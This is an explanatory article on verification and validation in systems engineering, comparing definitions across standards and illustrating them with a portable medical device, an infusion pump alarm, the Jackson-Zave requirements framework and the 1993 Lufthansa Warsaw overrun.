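# Verification and validation in systems engineering, and whether validation requires understanding the design

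## Two questions about any product

Verification and validation are two kinds of checks engineers do before they release a product. Engineers verify a product by showing that it meets its written requirements, and validate it by showing that it serves its intended use in its intended setting. They can also validate the requirements themselves, before anything exists to test. Both are routine in systems engineering, which deals with products whose many parts, users and surroundings have to work together. Software engineers, aircraft makers and medical device makers use the same two terms, though their official definitions differ in detail. People mix the terms up in good part because they are near synonyms in everyday English.

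### The chain from need to use

Product development starts with needs, which are what users and other affected people want, whether or not anyone has written it down. Engineers turn these needs into requirements, each a written statement of something the product must achieve. They work out a design from the requirements, and somebody builds the product from the design. The product is then used in an environment that includes weather, other equipment and tired operators.

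A specification is the set of written statements against which people check a product. Pezzè and Young (2008), in *A Framework for Test and Analysis*, a textbook chapter on software testing, treat "specification" and "implementation" as roles, so one document can be either. A detailed design is the implementation when engineers compare it with the overall design, and the specification when they compare program code with it.

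INCOSE's *Verification and Validation in Context*, a diagram from the International Council on Systems Engineering, attaches both kinds of question to every link. Slightly reworded, they run like this:

| What engineers are checking | Verification | Validation |
|---|---|---|
| The written set of needs | Have we defined the needs correctly? | Are we building the right thing? |
| The requirements | Have we defined the requirements correctly? | Are we building the right thing? |
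| The design | Did we design it correctly? | Do we have the right design? |
| The built system | Did we build it right? | Did we build the right thing? |
| The system in operation | Is the system still right? | Do we still have the right system? |

In the right-hand column, the comparison is always with what people originally wanted. In the left-hand column, it is with a document, either the one from the previous step or the organisation's rules for writing such a document. According to Pezzè and Young, verification checks two descriptions for consistency, while validation compares a description, or a running system, with actual needs.

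The bottom row covers surroundings because they can make a product fail once it is in use. Holloway draws lessons about checking software from the 1940 collapse of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge in *From Bridges and Rockets, Lessons for Software Systems*. Armstrong (2019) lists the bridge under "surrounding environment" in a set of conference slides, *Famous Failures Revisited*, citing high winds and oscillation.

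### Boehm's two questions

Most engineers first meet the distinction as a pair of questions from Barry Boehm, who worked on software at TRW, an American defence contractor. He discussed the subject in a conference paper, *Guidelines for verifying and validating software requirements and design specifications* (1979), and a magazine article, *Verifying and Validating Software Requirements and Design Specifications* (1984). *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems* gives his 1984 wording. The validation question is "am I building the right product?" and the verification question is "am I building the product right?" Easterbrook (2010), in *the difference between verification and validation*, reprints an explanation he drafted in the 1990s for the NASA facility that checks software independently of its developers. His version uses "we" instead of "I" and "system" instead of "product".

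Boehm was writing about checks on paper, and both of his titles refer to requirements and design specifications rather than finished programs. In the abstract of his 1984 article, he says the aim is to find software problems early in the life cycle, when they are relatively easy to handle. On the first day of a project, with only a page of requirements, someone can already ask whether this is the right product. Boehm's *Seven Basic Principles of Software Engineering* lists continuous validation second. Easterbrook likewise criticizes many textbooks for putting validation only at the beginning and end of a project, as though customers could state everything they want at the outset and never change their minds. In practice, requirements change during the work, partly because new software makes new things possible.

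### A portable device

Joseph Tartal, an official at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), follows an imaginary medical device through design in *Quality Management System Regulation (QMSR)*, training slides for a rule that took effect on 2 February 2026. His example shows how each question is useful. The slides also cite an FDA finding that adequate design controls might have prevented 44% of voluntary device recalls between October 1983 and September 1989. That figure covers design controls as a whole and doesn't separate the contributions of verification and validation.

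A user needs to be able to carry the device. The firm calls this "portable", which nobody can check as it stands, so the team translates it into a weight. The team first writes 3 lb ± 1 kg, then notices the mixed units and corrects the entry to 3 lb ± 1 lb. Because a kilogram is about 2.2 lb, the first version would have allowed anything from 0.8 lb to 5.2 lb, while the corrected one allows 2 lb to 4 lb. The team found the error by reading the specification, without a device to examine. Pezzè and Young class checks for inconsistent, ambiguous or otherwise ill-formed statements as verification of the specification itself.

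Someone then puts the device on a calibrated scale and finds that it weighs 3.2 lb. This settles whether the device meets the weight requirement, and anyone with a good scale would get the same answer without knowing what the device is for. But the measurement doesn't show whether 3 lb was the right requirement. That figure came from someone's idea of who would carry the device and what else they would be carrying.

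In Tartal's story that idea turns out to be incomplete. At a review, the team identifies a new main place of use, the ocean, and new users: lifeguards, beach patrols and the Coast Guard. These people already carry equipment. The reading of 3.2 lb is as true as before, but the team now has to consider it together with everything else in the bag. So the team writes a further requirement, that the device must fit a specified emergency bag, obtains samples of the bag, and confirms that the device fits when the bag is packed. (The slides give the dimensions as 3 × 2 × 1 inches. At 3.2 lb that would make the device about 30% denser than lead, so one should not look for it in a catalogue.)

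After this, the firm puts production units into bags that Coast Guard personnel use at several locations. The crews rate the weight as negligible and having the device in the bag as necessary and important.

Weighing the device could not have produced that result, because whether its weight is negligible depends on the people carrying it in a loaded bag at work. But the crews' reports are poor evidence that the device is within its weight limit, since crews who find 3.2 lb negligible would probably not notice 4.1 lb either. The reports are also opinions from particular crews in particular places. The rule requires firms to document acceptance criteria for validation, but Tartal does not say how many crews would have had to complain for the device to fail. Easterbrook calls validation "extremely subjective" and verification relatively objective if the documents are precise enough. The example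 supports this, although setting the 3 lb figure also took judgement.

### Four outcomes

A product can pass verification and fail validation, or the reverse, so there are four possible combinations of results. "Not verified" can mean that a product failed a check or that nobody ran one. A 3.2 lb device that no one has weighed meets its weight requirement but is still unverified. In the cases below, "not verified" means that the product failed a check.

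The device in the slides ends up both verified and validated: it is within its limits, and the crews want it.

Suppose instead that the crews, already overloaded, had taken to leaving it at the station. It would still weigh 3.2 lb and fit the bag, and every verification record in the firm's file would still be correct, but the product would fail validation. In Pezzè and Young's terms, it is dependable, because it is consistent with its specification, but not useful, because it does not meet its actual goals. Easterbrook believes, though he gives no figures, that most software-related accidents have this kind of failure as their root cause, with software doing the wrong thing in a situation its developers should have anticipated. He was replying to a reader who doubted that anything so subjective deserved a formal process, and who pointed out that experts once called the home computer a foolish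 idea. Easterbrook mostly accepts the objection for consumer products, which he is content to let the market validate, but not for safety-critical software, where a failure may hurt someone.

It is also common for a device to serve its purpose but fail its specification. Suppose the devices in one batch weigh 4.1 lb, a tenth of a pound over the limit, and the crews are as happy with them as before. The limit may have been too strict, in which case the firm can raise it through a change procedure that the FDA's rule also governs. Or the extra weight may come from a wrong component that will cause problems later. The crews' satisfaction doesn't show which explanation is right, so the firm has reason to investigate the discrepancy even when no user minds.

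The Mars Climate Orbiter, a spacecraft that NASA lost in 1999, failed on both counts. Bahill and Henderson (2005) examined it in *Requirements development, verification, and validation exhibited in famous failures*, and Armstrong returns to it. One organisation worked in English units and another in metric. Armstrong treats this as the root cause, though not the only factor, and lists the missed check as a verification of units in the interface document, which specifies what one team's part passes to another's. The error was of the same kind as the 3 lb ± 1 kg mistake, but nobody caught this one on paper.

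### Ways of checking

NASA's *Distinctions between Product Verification and Product Validation*, a section of the agency's systems engineering handbook, lists four methods: test, analysis, inspection and demonstration. In a test, people operate the product under controlled conditions and measure what happens. Analysis means calculation or simulation, such as adding up the weights of the parts from the drawings before the device is built. In an inspection, people examine the product without running it, by eye or with simple instruments. In a demonstration, they run it to see whether it does the job, usually without detailed measurement. These categories overlap, and engineers could reasonably classify weighing the device as either inspection or test.

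A black-box test looks only at a product's inputs and outputs, while a glass-box test uses knowledge of how the product works inside. SEBoK's *System Validation*, an article in an online guide to the systems engineering body of knowledge, associates verification with the glass box and validation with the black box. This is a fair rule of thumb, since users mostly care about effects, but it doesn't always hold. For example, weighing a sealed device is verification, even though it is a black-box test.

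Formal proof is a fifth method, used chiefly for software and digital hardware. Someone writes the specification in mathematical notation and then proves that the program satisfies it for every possible input. Pezzè and Young's book gives the example of a one-line program that adds two 32-bit integers. There are 2³² × 2³² = 2⁶⁴ possible pairs of inputs, about 1.8 × 10¹⁹. Testing them all at a billion per second would take about 585 years, whereas a single proof covers every pair. (The book gives 30,000 years because of an error in the powers of ten, but testing every pair is impractical either way.)

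Any practical amount of testing therefore leaves most inputs untried, so a faulty program may pass. Pezzè and Young call this optimistic inaccuracy. Many automatic analyses are instead pessimistic. They may reject correct programs, and their false alarms can hide real faults. No method avoids both errors for every program, because Alan Turing proved that no procedure can decide, for every program and input, whether the program will ever stop, and almost every interesting question about program behaviour includes that question. The tools have improved since 2008, when Pezzè and Young concluded that complete proofs were generally infeasible for practical programs in full detail, though sometimes worth the effort for a small critical part such as the safety interlock in a medical device.

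A proof needs an exact specification, which ties it closely to verification. The adding program is written in Java, where adding 1 to 2,147,483,647, the largest value of the integer type it uses, gives a large negative number. Someone could correctly prove that the program performs Java's addition, but a person totalling a bill would have to decide whether that is the addition they want. Proof can still help with validation if engineers derive consequences from a specification and show them to users, who may well say they never wanted them.

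The other methods are even easier to use for both verification and validation, and NASA lists the same four methods for both. In verification, engineers use them to compare the product with each "shall" statement in the approved requirements. In validation, they use them to find out whether typical users can do their work with the product under realistic conditions, and they refer to the concept of operations, a document that describes how people are to use the product. In Tartal's emergency bag example, the firm used the same method for both activities by putting its device into a real Coast Guard bag twice. The first time, the team verified the device by comparing it with a written requirement about fit. The second time, crews carried the bag on duty to validate that the device met their needs.

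Easterbrook explained the distinction between verification and validation, then advised NASA's practitioners to forget it and think of a single toolbox for asking different kinds of questions about software. This is good advice for choosing a method. He has since studied climate models, which have no detailed specification because scientists build them by repeated refinement, and he finds that many of the same tools work there with some adjustment. But when a climate model passes a check, the modeller cannot report that it meets its specification, so the result has to count as evidence for something else.

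## What the standards mean by validation

People who build simulation models use "validation" to mean a check against the real world. Aircraft engineers use it for a review of written requirements, and medical device makers use it for a trial of the finished product. Each group can cite a standard or handbook that supports its usage. A customer therefore can't learn much from a certificate marked "validated" until the supplier explains what it validated, against what, and when.

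### Validating a product

Several bodies have copied their definition of validation from ISO, the International Organization for Standardization. ISO 9000, a vocabulary for quality management, defines validation as confirming with objective evidence that "the requirements for a specific intended use or application have been fulfilled". SEBoK's *Validation (glossary)* quotes this from the 2015 edition. Armstrong's *Validation* (2011) reproduces an earlier ISO vocabulary, which defines verification as the same kind of confirmation for "specified requirements", so only the wording about intended use distinguishes the two terms.

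ISO's wording leaves a good deal open. Under the notes to the *validation* entry in IUPAC's glossary for chemists, evidence can come from a test, an alternative calculation or a review of documents, and the conditions of use can be real or simulated. A firm could therefore validate a product without any user touching it. It could also write the requirements for the intended use by itself. SEBoK inserts "(stakeholder)" before "requirements" to make clear whose they are, and treats validation as a question of whether the product satisfies needs "as stated and agreed". That still leaves out needs nobody has stated. The makers of the portable device could have satisfied every agreed need before anyone mentioned the Coast Guard.

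The setting matters more in ISO/IEC/IEEE 15288, a standard on the processes in a system's life. It defines validation as activities that build confidence that a system can achieve its intended use, goals and objectives in its operational environment. The current edition (ISO, 2023) lists validation after "transition", the process of moving a system into its place of use, but a team can start validating much earlier. Electropedia's *validation* (2024), an entry in an electrical engineering vocabulary, combines the ISO 9000 definition with a note about the operational environment.

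NASA's engineers validate a product by comparing it with its concept of operations. They can do this in every phase of a project, using models in place of the finished product. NASA links a project's success to frequent validation in the first two phases, when engineers can still change direction at reasonable cost.

Medical device makers have less freedom. The FDA's quality regulation has incorporated ISO 13485, the industry's quality management standard, since 2 February 2026, so clause 7.3.7, on validation, now has legal force in the United States. According to Tartal, the firm must write a validation plan with its methods, acceptance criteria and statistical techniques. It must also use representative product (units like those it will sell), confirm that any connections to other equipment work, and finish validation before release.

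The FDA's regulation also takes its vocabulary from the 2015 edition of ISO 9000. ISO's *Quality management* (2026) replaced that edition in May 2026, about three months after the regulation took effect, and modified some of the definitions.

### Validating requirements

Aircraft engineers validate requirements. SAE International's *Guidelines for Development of Civil Aircraft and Systems* (2023), usually known as ARP4754B, pairs "validation of requirements" with "verification of the design implementation". Here, validating requirements means showing that they are correct and complete. Siemens, which sells tools for checking electronic designs, quotes a near-identical definition from DO-254, the companion guidance for airborne electronic hardware. Fulton and Vandermolen, in *Validation*, a book chapter on DO-254, add that hardware teams validate only derived requirements (those that arise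 from design decisions) and do so by review, analysis or even test.

If the requirements are correct and complete, and the product meets every one of them, then it is the right product. This argument is sound, but completeness is hard to establish. Reviewers can't find a missing requirement just by reading the existing ones, so they need another source, such as a hazard study or a conversation with pilots. A trial with users doesn't depend on a complete list, because a user may run into a problem that no requirement covers, but it tests only the conditions that come up during the trial.

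Timing can also weaken the aerospace check. *A Practical Approach for Integral Process of Aircraft Systems Validation and Verification* (2026) deals with projects that were well advanced when compliance with ARP4754 became mandatory. Engineers on these projects have to validate requirements that an existing design already follows, so they are probably tempted to find them correct.

None of this means that aircraft makers skip trials. According to Armstrong, the US Federal Aviation Administration's 2006 systems engineering manual limited "validation" to checking that requirements are correct and complete, and dealt elsewhere, under other names, with the activities others call validation.

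### An alarm on an infusion pump

Suppose a firm is developing an infusion pump, which pushes a drug through a thin tube into a patient's vein at a set rate. If the tube kinks, the patient stops receiving the drug, so the firm writes a requirement that the pump shall sound an alarm within 30 seconds of a blockage. (The numbers in this example are invented.)

A team that validates this requirement in the aerospace sense can work at a desk. It asks doctors how long patients can safely go without the drug, and it calculates how quickly the pump can detect a blockage. The pump detects a blockage from the rise in pressure, but the tube stretches as the pressure rises, so the pump has to push in another 0.5 mL before the alarm goes off. That takes 18 seconds at 100 mL an hour and half an hour at 1 mL an hour. With this way of detecting blockages, the requirement is easy to meet for a fast infusion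 and impossible for a slow one. The team has to find out whether patients on slow infusions need a warning within 30 seconds, and then change either the requirement or the design. It may also notice that nobody has written down how loud the alarm should be, or what should happen if a nurse silences it and the blockage remains. The evidence in the file consists of medical advice, a calculation and the minutes of a review.

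To validate the pump in the medical device sense, the firm sets up representative units in a real or simulated ward, where nurses work with the usual noise and other patients to look after. Someone blocks a tube without warning, and observers record whether a nurse notices, goes to the right bed and clears the blockage. The plan has to define success in advance. If the firm wants 95% confidence that nurses will respond properly at least 95% of the time, 59 successes in 59 trials are enough, because if the true success rate were only 95%, the probability of that result would be 0.95⁵⁹, or about 4.8%. This assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use, so 59 trials with the same two nurses on a quiet afternoon would be much weaker evidence.

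Each kind of evidence can miss problems that the other would reveal. If every trial runs at 100 mL an hour, the pump passes and nobody learns about the half-hour delay. A desk review may not reveal that the ventilator at the next bed makes the same sound. If the nurses' trial exposes that problem, a device maker will report that the pump failed validation. An aircraft engineer would more likely conclude that the requirements were incomplete and that the earlier validation had missed something.

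Medical firms also check their requirements, but under a different heading. Tartal explains that clause 7.3.3 of ISO 13485 requires a firm's design inputs to be complete, unambiguous and free of conflicts. This check is close to what aerospace engineers call validation, but the medical standard places it four clauses before validation.

### Who checks, and how thoroughly

The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) covers both verification and validation in one standard, IEEE 1012. Under the current edition, IEEE 1012-2024, they determine whether the output of each development activity conforms to that activity's requirements, and whether the product satisfies its intended use and user needs (IEEE, 2025). The first edition, published in 1986, covered plans for software verification and validation. The current one extends to whole systems, hardware and the interfaces between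 them, including off-the-shelf products.

The 2004 edition (IEEE, 2005) gives a longer account of validation. It says that software should meet the system requirements assigned to it, solve the right problem, and satisfy its intended use and users. Solving the right problem includes modelling physical laws correctly and making proper assumptions about the system. Checking the 0.5 mL figure for the tube would therefore count as validation, as would the nurses' trial. Validation takes place alongside development rather than being left to the end.

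How much reviewers do depends on the software's integrity level, a measure of its importance. The 2004 edition has an example scheme with four levels. At level 4, a failure would have grave consequences, such as a death, that nothing could mitigate. At level 1, a failure would hardly matter. The pump's alarm code would belong near the top, and the code that dims its screen near the bottom. The system as a whole takes the highest level of any of its parts, and a program that generates code takes the level of the code it affects. At level 4, reviewers might write a formal hazard analysis that considers failures in each module. At level 3, they might look only at significant failures and record them informally during a design review.

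IEEE also defines independent verification and validation. The organisation that does it must be technically, managerially and financially independent of the developers. Wallace and Fujii (1989), in *Software Verification and Validation*, trace the methodology to the loss of a Mariner spacecraft, after a programming error involving a hyphen led its Atlas booster to steer by the wrong data. The US Air Force then required independent reviews of the guidance equations and software for mission-critical launches. (They date the loss to 1961, but Mariner 1 flew in July 1962.)

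Independent reviewers cost more, but they can rederive the developers' algorithms from basic principles and run their own tests. Wallace and Fujii, who later helped lead the group behind the 2004 IEEE standard, compare this with cheaper arrangements. Reviewers inside the developers' systems engineering group already know the system but lose some objectivity. Reviewers in a quality assurance department mostly audit and witness other people's tests. Reviewers who work for the users bring the users' point of view but see only formal deliveries, so they tend to find errors late.

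An independent reviewer may not be close to the users, either. Wallace and Fujii have the verification and validation group check the software against overall system requirements and objectives, while the user group makes sure that it satisfies operational needs. The user group therefore does much of what NASA or a device maker would call validation.

### Validating a model

Suppose the pump maker now writes a simulation of a hospital ward to estimate how long nurses take to reach a pump after its alarm sounds. Programmers verify the simulation by checking that the code correctly implements the description of the ward that they started from. They validate it by checking that its results match what happens on a real ward closely enough for its purpose. Armstrong notes that INCOSE's handbook includes this sense of validation next to ISO's.

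A widely followed routine from the 1960s has three steps. First, people who know the ward judge whether the model's behaviour is plausible. For instance, waiting times should rise if each nurse has twice as many patients. Next, the modellers check their assumptions, such as how fast nurses walk and whether they always go to the nearest bed first. Finally, they feed in conditions from the real ward and compare the model's output with the records.

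In the last step, the modellers have to decide how much error is acceptable. Say nurses on the real ward take 54 seconds on average and the firm will accept an error of 3 seconds, so the model's average has to lie between 51 and 57. Ten runs of the model give an average of 55 seconds with a standard deviation of 4. The 95% confidence interval for the model's true average is then about 52.1 to 57.9 seconds. Part of this interval lies outside the limits, so the modellers can't yet accept the model, even though 55 is within them. If they make 40 runs and get the same average and spread, the interval shrinks to about 53.7 to 56.3, and the model passes. This result applies only to the conditions they compared, so a model that works for the day shift may be wrong about nights.

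ISO allows firms to validate a product under simulated conditions, so a firm might use this model of the ward as part of its evidence about the pump. But a valid model doesn't make the pump valid, and if the model is wrong, the evidence may be wrong too.

This table compares the various meanings:

| Source of the meaning | What people validate | What they compare it with | Who does it | When |
|---|---|---|---|---|
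| ISO 9000 | Anything with an intended use | Requirements for that use | Anyone | Any time |
| ISO/IEC/IEEE 15288 | A system | Its intended use, goals and objectives, in its operational environment | Not part of the definition | Across the life cycle |
| NASA's handbook | A product, or an early model of it | The concept of operations | Engineers, with typical users | Every phase, especially the first two |
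| ARP4754B and DO-254 | Requirements (in DO-254, only derived ones) | What the product should do, to see if they are correct and complete | Not part of the definition | Ideally before anyone builds the product |
| ISO 13485, clause 7.3.7 | Representative product | Its intended use | The manufacturer | Before release |
| IEEE 1012 | Systems, software, hardware and their documents | Intended use and user needs | Any organisation, sometimes an independent one | Alongside development |
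| Simulation practice | A model | The real system | Modellers, with people who know the system | Before relying on the model |

### An older meaning, and a complaint about it

The 2004 edition of the IEEE standard gives two definitions of validation, a newer one about solving the right problem and an older one from a 1990 glossary. In the older sense, engineers validate a system by determining whether it "satisfies specified requirements". They verify the output of a development phase by checking it against conditions set at the start of that phase. Both checks compare something with a document, but validation goes back to the original requirements rather than just to the start of the phase.

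This distinction is useful because small departures, each acceptable at the time, can add up to a large one. But under the older definition, weighing the finished portable device would be validation, and the Coast Guard crews' opinions would be irrelevant to it.

The older wording survives in DOE's *Validation*, an entry in the US Department of Energy's glossary, which gives both IEEE meanings, joined by "or". DOE's *Verification and Validation* gives a single definition for the two activities together, which covers whether the requirements are complete and correct, whether each phase conforms to the one before, and whether the final system complies with specified requirements. That definition doesn't mention users or use. Measurement scientists, whose definition IUPAC records, treat validation as a kind of verification in which the specified requirements are adequate for the intended use.

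Armstrong collected competing definitions of validation for a talk at INCOSE's 2011 symposium, and argued that validation was losing what distinguished it from verification. One textbook on his list defines validation as checking that a system meets all the requirements the customer initially specified. Another defines it as evaluating the system against the customer's operational need, in the most realistic environment achievable. EIA 632, a systems engineering standard, mentions trials with real users only in a note, as something that may be appropriate in some cases.

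He thought the confusion was affecting people's work. During appraisals, firms told him they didn't do validation because the customer did. When he asked students to name validation risks, they mostly named the risk of failing to meet a technical specification, and they proposed extra testing and more design margin as remedies. Few suggested visiting the site or showing a prototype to the people who would use or maintain the product. He also described a discussion meant to validate a maximum delivery time for messages. The participants noticed a possible conflict with a reliability requirement, since a lost message never arrives. But nobody asked whether the specified time made any difference to operations.

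Armstrong says the result is unhappy customers and products that don't work in the real world. His evidence consists of impressions from classes and appraisals, without counts, and it doesn't show that the definitions caused these problems. He also suggests that engineers may naturally concentrate on their immediate target, the specification. If so, a better definition would help only a little, and his practical advice to visit sites and try models and prototypes with operators is probably more useful.

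Still, the wording matters when a contract or a regulator calls for validation, because a firm can then choose the meaning that is cheapest to satisfy. One remedy is to state each time what is being validated. Armstrong reproduces a table by Scukanec and van Gaasbeek that separates validation of requirements from validation of the product. Validating requirements means checking whether they properly represent what the customer needs, while validating the product means checking whether it satisfies those needs when representative operators use it in a representative environment. Those labels would settle most of the disagreement between the aircraft engineer and the device maker.

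### Understanding the design

None of these definitions mentions understanding the design. Under ISO 9000's definition, a firm could validate a pump whose sealed mechanism it had bought from a supplier, as long as it had objective evidence about the pump in use. Clause 7.3.7 adds conditions about plans, statistics and representative units, but none on Tartal's list requires knowing how those units work. NASA's typical users only have to operate the product. IEEE even allows reviewers to use other sources or reconstruct what they need if the documents for existing software are unavailable.

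Knowledge of the design matters less directly. When reviewers check a software design under IEEE's standard, they aim partly to show that nobody has introduced unintended features, and NASA's software engineering handbook has similar wording. A trial with nurses is weak evidence of this, because the pump may have an unintended feature that nobody triggered. Reviewers who can read the design and trace each part of it to a requirement are more likely to find such a feature.

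Aircraft engineers who validate requirements need above all to understand the problem. But the calculation about slow infusions also depended on knowing that the pump senses pressure and that the tube stretches. A doctor who didn't know this could still have decided that patients need a warning within 30 seconds, but couldn't have worked out that this pump was unable to give one. Similarly, modellers can compare a model's output with hospital records without knowing how the model works, but they need to know its assumptions to check them.

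Wallace and Fujii do require an unbiased verification and validation group with a "comprehensive engineering understanding of the technical problems and the possible solutions", so that it can judge whether the software performs properly or contains errors. This understanding need not include the particular design. An engineer could know every usual way to build a blockage alarm and still not know how this one works.

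## How a product can meet its specification and still be wrong

The program in the infusion pump monitors only pressure, and sounds an alarm when the sensor reading passes a limit. Someone at the firm believed that the pressure rises whenever the drug stops reaching the patient. This is true when the tube is kinked. But if the tube slips off the needle, the drug runs onto the sheets, the pressure stays low and the alarm doesn't sound, even though the program meets its specification.

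Michael Jackson, a software consultant in London, and Pamela Zave, a researcher at AT&T, worked out in the 1990s how beliefs like this one connect a specification to a requirement. Engineers can use their account to find the exact step in the reasoning that a check against the specification leaves out.

### Assumptions, specification and requirement

*Deriving Specifications from Requirements*, by Jackson and Zave, treats a requirement as a statement about the environment that the machine is supposed to make true. It uses "specification" more narrowly than usual, to mean a description of only what the machine does at its boundary with the world, in terms of events that involve both, such as a button press or a signal from a sensor.

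Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, uses a lift as an example. The customer wants the car to stop level with the floor, but the computer can only switch the motor on and off and read a sensor in the shaft. The program therefore relies on two facts about the lift. The sensor comes on when a rising car is 8.25 inches below the floor, and the car rises another 8 inches after the motor goes off. So if the program switches the motor off when the sensor comes on, the car stops a quarter of an inch below the floor. If a worn brake let the car run on for 10 inches, it would stop 1.75 inches too high, even though the program had switched the motor off when it was supposed to.

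Call the requirement R, the specification S and the environment assumptions D. (Jackson writes E for the assumptions, but many textbooks use D, for "domain".) The engineers' argument has to have this form:

D, S ⊢ R

The symbol ⊢ means that R follows from D and S by logic alone. Any other fact about the environment required for the argument must go into D, where somebody can check it.

Atlee, Berry and colleagues (2020) point out in their university course slides, *Software Requirements Specification & Analysis*, that D and S must also be consistent with each other. Anything follows from a contradiction, so if D and S contradicted each other, engineers could "prove" any requirement.

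Easterbrook (2004), in *What are requirements?*, a draft textbook chapter, derives four checks from this scheme. In verification, engineers check that the program satisfies S, and that S and D together give R. In validation, they check that they have found all the relevant requirements, and that they have found and understood all the relevant facts about the environment. He thinks engineers could in principle automate both verification checks if the documents were precise enough. His view that validation is subjective seems right for R, which depends on what people want, but too strong for much of D, which includes facts that engineers can measure, such as how far a lift runs on after the motor stops.

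### The reverse-thrust example

After landing, a jet can slow down by directing some of its engines' thrust forwards. Doing this in the air is extremely dangerous, so the control software has to prevent it. Easterbrook credits Jackson with the following example, which I give here in slightly different words:

- **R:** Reverse thrust is available if and only if the aircraft is moving on the runway.
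- **S:** Reverse thrust is available if and only if the wheel sensors are sending pulses.
- **D1:** The wheel sensors send pulses if and only if the wheels are turning.
- **D2:** The wheels are turning if and only if the aircraft is moving on the runway.

The software cannot sense whether the aircraft is moving on the runway, so S refers to pulses instead. By S, reverse thrust is available exactly when there are pulses. By D1, there are pulses exactly when the wheels are turning. By D2, the wheels are turning exactly when the aircraft is moving on the runway. R follows validly from these three statements.

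The trouble is that D2 is sometimes false. A tyre starts to spin because the runway drags on it. If there is enough water on the runway and the aircraft is fast enough, the tyre rides up on the water (this is called aquaplaning) and may hardly turn at all. The table shows what happens then, along with some other cases:

| Situation | Moving on runway | Wheels turning | Pulses | Reverse thrust available | S holds | R holds |
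|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruising | No | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Landing, dry runway | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Landing, wheels sliding on water | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Landing, dry runway, dead sensors | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
| Just after take-off, wheels still spinning | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

S holds in every row. A tester could feed the program every possible sequence of pulses without finding the problem, because water isn't one of the program's inputs. Even Easterbrook's second verification check would pass, since R follows from D and S.

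D1 can fail too, as the row with the dead sensors shows, and a false sensor reading also contributed to the Boeing 737 MAX accidents. Easterbrook adds that mice could stow away in the wheel compartment and use the wheels for exercise during the flight. Engineers have to judge how likely and how serious each such scenario is and decide whether to change the specification because of it, but he doesn't expect them to rule out every one.

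### Lufthansa flight 2904

Both Easterbrook and the Waterloo slides connect this example with a Lufthansa flight from Frankfurt that overran the runway at Warsaw on 14 September 1993. But according to Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw's *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994), the real aircraft's reversers didn't depend on wheel pulses. They would deploy only if the shock absorbers on both main landing gears were compressed, which took a load of at least 6,300 kg on each.

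The ground spoilers, panels on the wings that destroy lift after landing, had two alternative conditions. They would rise if both shock absorbers were under that load, or if the wheels on both main gears were turning at a speed equivalent to more than 72 knots. The wheel brakes depended on wheel speed alone. (The commission gives the threshold as 72 knots in its narrative, but as 80% of a computed reference speed in its description of the system.)

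The pilots had heard warnings of windshear, a sudden change in the wind, and came in about 20 knots fast, as Lufthansa's manual recommended. A storm front was crossing the airport. The tower reported a wind mostly from the side, but the aircraft had an 18-knot tailwind at touchdown, above the limit of 10. The right landing gear touched first, 770 metres along the 2,800-metre runway, at a ground speed of 170 knots. The pilot tried the wheel brakes, but they did not work. About four seconds after the first contact, the crew selected full reverse thrust, which did not work either.

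The left shock absorber compressed nine seconds after the right one. In that time the aircraft used another 755 metres of runway, leaving 1,275 metres. The spoilers were fully up two seconds later, and the reversers reached full power three seconds after that. The wheel brakes began to work about 13 seconds after the right gear touched down. The aircraft left the end of the runway at 72 knots, hit an embankment 90 metres further on and caught fire. Two of the 70 people on board died: the captain in the right-hand seat, who was checking his colleague's flying, and a passenger overcome by fumes.

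Two loads of 6,300 kg are only about a fifth of the aircraft's 58.9-tonne landing weight. But at that speed the wings were still carrying much of the weight, and the aircraft had landed banked to the right. The weight condition was also circular, because spoilers help to put weight on the wheels, and here that weight was required before they could deploy. The alternative condition, based on wheel speed, could have deployed them without it, but the spoilers stayed down, so that condition can't have been met either. A light touch on the left side would explain both failures, so having two conditions gave less protection than one might expect.

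The assumption that failed was roughly that both shock absorbers are under load whenever the aircraft has landed. The textbook version names the wrong sensor, though its lesson is correct. The commission found that the aircraft was serviceable, and the braking systems came on once their conditions were met. The commission didn't check the software against its specification, but it reported no sign that the computers departed from that specification.

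Still, the false assumption in the software doesn't fully explain the accident. The commission named the crew's decisions as the cause, and said the design of the braking logic and gaps in the operating manual had affected what the crew did. The pilots accepted too much tailwind and could still have abandoned the landing. The manual gave no method for calculating the extra runway a faster approach would need. D should also include the assumption that pilots will stay within the tailwind limit, which was false for this landing.

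Atlee and colleagues list three things engineers can do when D and S don't guarantee R, and all three would have been possible here. They can strengthen S, for instance by adding another way to detect a landing. They can strengthen D, perhaps with stricter rules about wind and standing water, but then someone has to show that crews follow them. Or they can weaken R by accepting that braking will sometimes start late, and allow for longer runways. The commission asked for a study of another option, an emergency override for the spoilers and reversers. This would have helped a crew in this position but also given pilots a new way to deploy the reversers in the air.

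### Fetzer and Smith on the limits of proof

Better testing of the software against S wouldn't have helped at Warsaw, and neither would a mathematical proof that it satisfied S for every input. Two philosophers had argued in the 1980s that this limit applies to proofs about programs in general.

*The Limits of Correctness* (1985), which Brian Cantwell Smith wrote for a conference on accidental nuclear war, begins with a false alarm. In 1960, an American early-warning radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the rising moon and reported a missile attack. Smith argues that every program depends on a model of the world, which includes some things and leaves out the rest. The specification also depends on a model, usually much the same one. A proof can therefore show that the program and specification agree, but if the model leaves out the moon, the proof won't cover what the computer does when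 the moon rises. Smith thought computer scientists should call such results proofs of relative consistency instead of proofs of correctness.

James Fetzer argued in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988) that a proof about a program cannot guarantee what will happen when someone runs it. Mathematicians can prove things about an abstract machine because its rules define what it does. A physical computer has parts that may wear out, overheat or contain a manufacturing fault, so the claim that it follows those rules needs evidence from experience. For instance, a proof that a program adds correctly doesn't cover a chip that adds some pairs of numbers wrongly.

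In 1989, ten computer scientists, several of them prominent in verification, wrote an angry letter to the journal complaining that Fetzer's article had misrepresented the aims of their field. The logician Jon Barwise was more sympathetic. He thought the underlying mistake, confusing a mathematical model with the thing it models, was a familiar danger in all applied mathematics. On this view, a proof about a program is like a calculation about a bridge, which is still useful even though it can't guarantee that the steel is sound.

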